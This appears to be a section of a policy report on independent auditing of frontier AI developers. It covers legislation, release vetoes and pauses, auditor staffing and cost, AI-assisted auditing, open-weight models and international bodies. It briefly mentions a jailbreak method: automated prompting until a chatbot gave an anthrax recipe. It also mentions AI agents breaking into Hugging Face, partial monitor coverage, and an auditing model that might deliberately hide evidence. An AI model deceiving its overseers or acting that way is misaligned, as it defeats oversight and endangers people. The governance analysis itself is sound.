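| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Usually, for the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office, through the developer's reports | Yes, if the Commission requires it |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes | A government agency | Yes; the agency could block or withdraw a model |

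The middle column is the weakest and would be the easiest to strengthen. A legislature could void any contract term that stops an evaluator from telling a named public authority about a serious danger. This would require no new agency and no agreement about tests. Evaluators would also no longer have to negotiate the right to warn with the companies whose permission they need for access.

### Bills in Congress

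The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI backs, would require the largest developers across the country to admit a licensed verifier, although each would pick its own. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI plan, published in June, to write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, which the company called "reverse federalism". A bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, appeared at about the same time.

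A federal law could extend Illinois's audits to every large developer in the country. Congress could also override the state laws without including audits, which would eliminate the only American audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit under it. So a company's support for federal rules reveals little until the text specifies what would happen to the stronger state ones.

None of this is close to becoming law. Senators blocked an AI bill on the day of the accord. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

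Amodei's proposals of June and November are the most demanding, because they would make outside testing compulsory and let a federal agency block or withdraw a model. Anthropic could gain from such rules, since a rich company can afford compliance more easily than a new one. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and they would remove the main excuse for not slowing down, that a competitor would carry on.

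### A veto that may already exist

The argument over whether the American government should be able to hold back a model may be partly out of date. In early June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. In August the White House met leading developers and produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House kept the framework confidential, which annoyed smaller AI companies. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the aim of safe innovation but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

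The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, goes further. It argues that Trump has taken control of releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without explicit authority from Congress. By its account, the White House decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it. Trump promised in September that he would never stifle the technology, but a company that wants federal contracts or fears new export rules can find it hard to refuse a White House request, even a formally voluntary one.

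If that account is right, the present arrangement has the disadvantages of a veto without the safeguards. Officials could hold back a model because it is dangerous, because its maker has offended someone, or to give a favoured competitor more time, and outsiders could not tell which. Without a formal decision, the company has nothing to appeal against. People who distrust government power over AI therefore have a reason to want a law, which could limit that power and require officials to give written reasons.

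### Should a referee be able to block a release?

Miranda Bogen objected to relying on outside testers because they can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody has a duty to fix what they find. Events at OpenAI support her, because people there saw danger and the tests went on. But such a duty is hard to write. If a referee finds that a company's monitors cover 70 per cent of the work done by its AI agents, the company might raise the figure to 75 per cent and declare the matter closed. Somebody has to decide whether that is enough, and the referee has to measure again.

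The simplest answer is to let the referee stop a model until it is satisfied. This would be quick, and it would prevent executives from weighing a warning against a release date. At present, a cautious company that delays may lose customers to a careless one. A rule that applied to both would remove much of that disadvantage.

There are good reasons not to give a referee a veto. At the illustrative error rates used earlier, about seven in ten alarms would be false. A false warning wastes some attention and reduces the referee's credibility somewhat, but a false veto could keep a useful product off the market for months. The referee is also badly placed to weigh that loss, and nobody elected it to make that decision.

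A veto would also change how other people treat the referee. Developers would show it less, for the same reason that pilots did not report their own mistakes to the FAA. Companies would have more reason to lobby it, sue it and hire away its staff. Customers and courts would take its decision to let a model through as a promise that the model was safe, whereas a referee that can only warn can say simply that it looked for certain dangers and did not find them.

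The usual proposals also focus on release, which is the wrong moment to intervene. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so even a strict power to block releases would not have applied to it. A power to interrupt the hacking tests after the outage in early July might have helped.

A short automatic pause would avoid some of these problems. When the referee issued a formal warning, the developer would have to suspend the activity it concerned, whether a release, a training run or an internal test, for up to 14 days. The developer would have to answer in writing during the pause, as recipients of an NTSB recommendation do, but much faster. The pause would then end unless a public authority extended it and gave its reasons. The referee could make developers stop and think, but only the authority, which answers to voters and courts, could impose a long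 delay.

The two false alarms a year in the earlier example, each causing a 14-day pause, would add up to only about four weeks of needless delay a year across the whole industry. The referee might still be tempted to use pauses too freely, since it would not bear the delay itself. Publishing each pause and its outcome, after removing anything that would help an attacker, would let others see if it did.

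In the EU, the Commission could already turn such a pause into a longer restriction. The United States has no agency with clear legal authority to do so, so Congress would have to create one. The six companies could establish the pause itself without a statute by writing it into the contracts they have promised to sign with auditors by 31 December.

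## Staff, money, speed and reach

Even if every company signs a good contract with its auditor, few people can do the auditing. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI, which designs audits but doesn't carry them out, had raised $7.5 million by January towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

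The UK AI Security Institute is much larger. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government money, while its American counterpart will get about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff. But companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models, so despite its size it lacks the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

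The developers are far bigger than any of these bodies. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy of 0.05 per cent of capital spending would raise $10 million to $50 million from a leading company, which implies capital spending of $20 billion to $100 billion a year. Even $20 billion is more than 2,000 times what METR spent in 2024. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, 37 times the number of METR's staff, signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing too fast for humans to control.

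### How many people it would take

A referee doesn't need to be as big as the companies it watches. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, which gives a starting point for a rough estimate. The other assumptions are:

- The referee covers the six companies that signed the White House accord.
- It watches each of them for the four risks on Amodei's list (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research), which makes 24 assignments.
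- Each assessor does three eleven-week assessments a year and spends the other 19 weeks on leave, training and writing new tests.
- Every three assessors need one manager, security specialist or other support worker.
- Average pay is $400,000, near the middle of the $285,548 to $503,116 advertised in METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026).
- Each assessment uses $400,000 of tokens, the amount METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, as Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported.

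| Schedule | Assessments a year | Assessors | Total staff | Pay and tokens a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment every four months | 72 | 60 | 80 | $61 million |
| Continuous cover | 113 | 95 | 127 | $96 million |

The four-monthly schedule resembles one in the Mass Wins Act, a Massachusetts bill that would also require yearly audits of whether companies follow their own safety practices. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes the bill as the kind safety advocates have long wanted.

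The least certain assumption is the size of the team. METR was answering one question with a cooperative company, and it has since placed six people at Anthropic. If each of the 24 assignments needed six people, continuous cover would take about 300 staff and cost about $166 million, or $28 million per company, which is still within the range of Koivula and Tlaie's levy. But tokens could cost more than this. The UK institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). OpenAI paid for the tokens in the Hugging Face investigation, and a referee that relies on such funding can't run a longer test than the company is willing to pay for.

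### Finding the people

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, says METR can raise the money it needs and would like to be many times larger, but can't find enough qualified people. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the necessary skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, would set a standard that makes the shortage worse. He told Krywko that an audit team must have expertise in every role on the development team, and that if the auditors lack a role, "then that role can't be audited". Boeing's software shows why he worries, since the FAA did not fully understand the company's safety assessments until after a crash. But his rule is too strict for many of the questions a referee would ask. A referee could find out whether the monitors were running at OpenAI, or who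 had complained about them, without anyone on its staff having trained a frontier model. It would need staff with that experience to judge whether a new training method explains a jump in ability. It could employ a few such specialists and move them between companies, provided they didn't share one company's secrets with another.

Similarly, Brundage told Kahn that he would build teams from accountants, security testers, academics and staff of AI safety nonprofits, so that no one person needs every skill. This widens the pool of recruits, though the people who know most about frontier models will still be the hardest to hire.

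Developers can easily outbid a referee for staff. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the UK institute earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Shares widen the gap. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to be worth $900 billion soon. A referee that bans such holdings requires some recruits to give up a fortune. Some will accept that and serve for a few years as a public service, but a referee that relies on them will keep losing people just as they become useful.

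Growth will also take time. If METR doubled its staff every year, it would have 140 people in August 2028. Illinois's compulsory audits begin that year, and California has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by then, so the timing is just about possible. But experienced assessors would have less time for assessments because they would have to train the newcomers. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they are drafting a bill to have the government do some of the work until enough private organisations exist. The American institute could pay for about a sixth of the four-monthly schedule with its present $10 million.

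The effect of a shortage of assessors on developers would depend on whether the law requires an assessment before release. If assessments are voluntary, a company in a hurry can release its model without one. If they are required, the company has to wait its turn, which gives it a good reason to help pay for training more assessors.

### Assessments and release dates

METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An eleven-week assessment that began with Opus 5.5 would have ended about four weeks after the stronger model came out.

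Speed matters less for a study of a company than for a test of a model. If managers ignore staff who report problems, they will probably still ignore them after the next release. A well-prepared team can test a model quickly. The UK institute published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A referee could therefore run fast tests for each release alongside slower studies of the company, though the fast tests would find mainly the obvious problems.

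Replacing tests that have become too easy may be harder than running tests on time. METR wrote in a 2026 job advertisement that its best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete, was close to saturation. It expected to have a replacement running on models within 6 to 18 months. A developer that puts out a major release every seven weeks could release four to eleven models in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

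### Using AI to audit AI

AI could do some of this work. It can read activity logs, rerun a company's tests and check whether a report matches the records behind it. METR has already used it to analyze data at Anthropic. Simpler automation also helps. Testers at the UK institute used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax.

But AI can't make an engineer available for an interview sooner, or make a company's lawyers finish their redactions. Suppose AI could do half of an eleven-week assessment ten times as fast. The assessment would then take about six weeks, making the referee 1.8 times as fast as before. If the developer's rate of progress has meanwhile doubled, as METR tentatively estimated for Anthropic, the referee would still be slightly slower relative to the developer than it was before.

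An AI model used to look for misconduct by the same model or a closely related one may share the blind spot that let the misconduct through. It could also deliberately omit evidence from its summary. Nobody has reported either problem in METR's work. Still, a referee should avoid relying only on the developer's own models, particularly when judging whether those models can be trusted.

A second model from another developer would help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a referee plants 50 invented violations in a set of logs and each model misses ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about two of the 50. If both miss the same ten, the second model catches nothing the first missed. The referee can run this test to see how much the mistakes overlap, and can have people read a random sample of the logs in which neither model found a violation.

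A referee could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so that the developer couldn't see its questions. Such a model would usually be weaker than the one under examination, but it may be good enough to search records for passwords used without permission.

### Developers that refuse, and models anyone can download

A referee that works by invitation can't enter a company that refuses, but it can buy and test the company's product and make the refusal public. Brundage expects business customers, insurers and investors to start asking for audits, and Kahn notes that a listed company without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if something went wrong. These pressures would work best on a company that needs outside money or large corporate customers, while a developer with a rich owner or a supportive government could ignore them.

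Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and test it as thoroughly as they like without asking the developer. But once people have copies, nobody can monitor all the uses, users can train the safeguards away, and the developer can't withdraw the model.

The research group Epoch AI showed in a controlled test that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues explain that the model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but it is still dangerous when a browser has more than 200 million users.

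Before an open-weight release, a referee should test the model after removing its safeguards and training it further, because some users will do both. After the release, a warning mainly helps defenders. In the Firefox case, for example, the browser's makers could get patches to users faster. An American or European referee might not hear of a Chinese model until it is released.

### China

By Epoch's count, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A referee with access to the leading American companies would see much of the most advanced work. But the Chinese model GLM 5.3 shows that a country with a far smaller share can still produce a model worth worrying about.

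American inspectors are unlikely to be stationed at Chinese developers, or Chinese inspectors at American ones. It would be more realistic for each country's institute to examine its own companies using agreed tests and exchange the results. China already has an institute similar to Britain's, according to The Star.

Each side would wonder whether the other was reporting honestly. Open-weight models offer a partial check, because an American institute can download a Chinese model and repeat the Chinese institute's tests. If the scores match, the Americans have some reason to believe the Chinese institute's reports on models they can't download. The check would be weaker for the most sensitive models, because a government has more reason to lie about them.

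### International versions of the referee

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a single body to bring together developers and outside evaluators. It would decide which tests mattered most and accredit the evaluators it delegated them to. In September 2023 they could find only six third-party evaluators of such risks to list, though they didn't claim the list was complete.

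The consortium would save scarce staff a lot of negotiation. Six developers and six evaluators need 36 separate agreements if each evaluator deals with each developer, but only 12 if each organisation deals with a central body. The consortium would also make duplication and gaps easier to notice, such as five teams testing for hacking while nobody tests for another risk. Its weakness is that developers would be members of the body that accredits their evaluators, much as in the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

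A scientific panel at the United Nations would involve companies less. Before the UN created its panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, supported by four working groups. The experts would write a yearly report for approval by a council of 40 states, which would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority.

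Under that rule, 27 states could rewrite a finding and 14 could block the whole report. Morse and colleagues accept this political influence because governments are more likely to act on a report they have approved. Requiring approval may be right for a survey of the evidence, but it would be a poor way to issue an urgent warning. The proposed working groups would be more useful for that, since they could publish preliminary reports on urgent topics without waiting for the council. The proposal gives the panel no inspectors, so the panel would still depend on evidence others had gathered.

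Inspectors from an agency modelled on nuclear safeguards could start by checking declared data centres and chips, which outsiders can already trace roughly by country. But counting chips wouldn't reveal what a company trained on them, and it would do little about models that people had already downloaded. The United States and China would also have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most closely guarded buildings.

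The two governments agreed to something much more modest in September 2026. During a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay but argued that the United States should keep its controls on exports to China.

A hotline can carry a warning only after someone understands what happened. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but the company did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could have truthfully told Beijing for nine days that it knew nothing about the attack.
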